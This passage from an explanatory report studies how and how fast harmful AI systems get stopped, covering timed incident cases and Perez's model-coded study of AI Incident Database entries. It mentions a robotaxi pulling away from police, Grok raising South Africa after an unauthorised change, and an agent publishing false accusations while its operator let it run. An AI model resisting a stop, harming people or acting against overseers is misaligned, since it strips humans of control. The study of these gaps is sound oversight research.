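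The main source of delay varied between cases. Google's engineers spent 30 of the 40 minutes preparing and applying the switch. Cloudflare took 21 of its 25 minutes to reverse the change after declaring an incident. Grok's failure in July 2025 began late in the evening, and most of the 16 hours probably passed before staff noticed. MJ Rathbun's operator had heard about the angry reaction from the agent itself and left it running, so most of that delay was probably deliberate.

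For DseWiki, how much of the 29 days was a delay in detection depends on whose detection counts. The volunteer noticed after nine days but could only delete pages. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, and Fortune (2026) reports that their activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to the company. If OpenAI first noticed just before those visits, the delay was almost the whole 29 days.

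A faster switch would clearly have helped at Google. In the other cases, either the stop was quick to carry out or the time it took can't be separated from the time spent deciding on it, so an earlier alarm or someone with standing permission to act would probably have helped more.

These cases are famous, several of them because they lasted so long. An account that an operator stops after two bad posts rarely makes the news, so an average of this table would not be representative of accounts in general.

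### Perez's study of 1,400 incidents

Perez, whose survey of laws appears above, also did a much broader study of how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code the other 1,400. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

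In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Only 13% of the stops came from anything like an automatic kill switch. Tay's shutdown counts as a private decision because Microsoft took the chatbot offline.

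Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop, so the 80% coded as no stop can include systems that were later withdrawn. In one case, a security robot bumped into a small child at a shopping mall and resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez codes the case as no stop. Under the same rule, an agent that published one false accusation and went offline the next day might count as never stopped.

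### Autonomy, law and technology

The more autonomous a system was, the more likely it was to be stopped. Of the systems that only return an output, 18% were stopped, compared with 23% of those that assist a human decision and 32% of those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. The pattern held when Perez controlled for the type of harm.

This result is compatible with the argument that autonomy leaves less time to respond, because a system can be more likely to stop eventually and still do more damage first. It is weak evidence about publishing accounts, because 81 of the 120 incidents with highly autonomous systems involved physical harm, and many of the systems were vehicles or robots, which regulators can ground. Perez doesn't claim to know why the rate rises.

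Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer. In the other, Grok kept bringing up South Africa in May 2025. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, so this is a weak example of resistance.

Perez then looked at why the system wasn't stopped in the 972 cases without a stop. In 340, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Among highly autonomous systems, technical gaps outnumbered legal ones by 30 to 5, but only 6 of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents.

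The legal majority depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told both models to classify AI-made content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting those as technical gaps would cut the legal share from 80% to 41%. Perez acknowledges that the finding depends on this classification, and that the rule also covered some cases where the operator's own system made the posts, including one about Grok's posts on X. In those cases, whether the operator could have turned the account off seems more important than a legal duty to remove posts.

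### How far to trust the coding

In about 80% of the incidents, the models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Many disagreements concerned operators who could have switched off their own systems but had no duty to, so the models could reasonably code that stop as either available or absent.

The two models can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a label is right. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding in five. Perez had deliberately picked hard cases, so this doesn't mean that a fifth of the whole set is wrong. The autonomy labels were among the least reliable, and Perez settled the contested ones by hand.

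The main finding holds up better. Perez counted most unclear cases as stops, and counting them as non-stops would raise the no-stop share to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically without correction, the share was 82.6%. But the database contains only reported incidents, and recoding cannot correct for the fact that quick, quiet stops are less likely to be reported.

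The study also doesn't record how long stops took. Perez coded whether a stop occurred, what kind it was and whether one was feasible, so a system that its operator halted within a minute and one that a court halted after three years both count as stopped.
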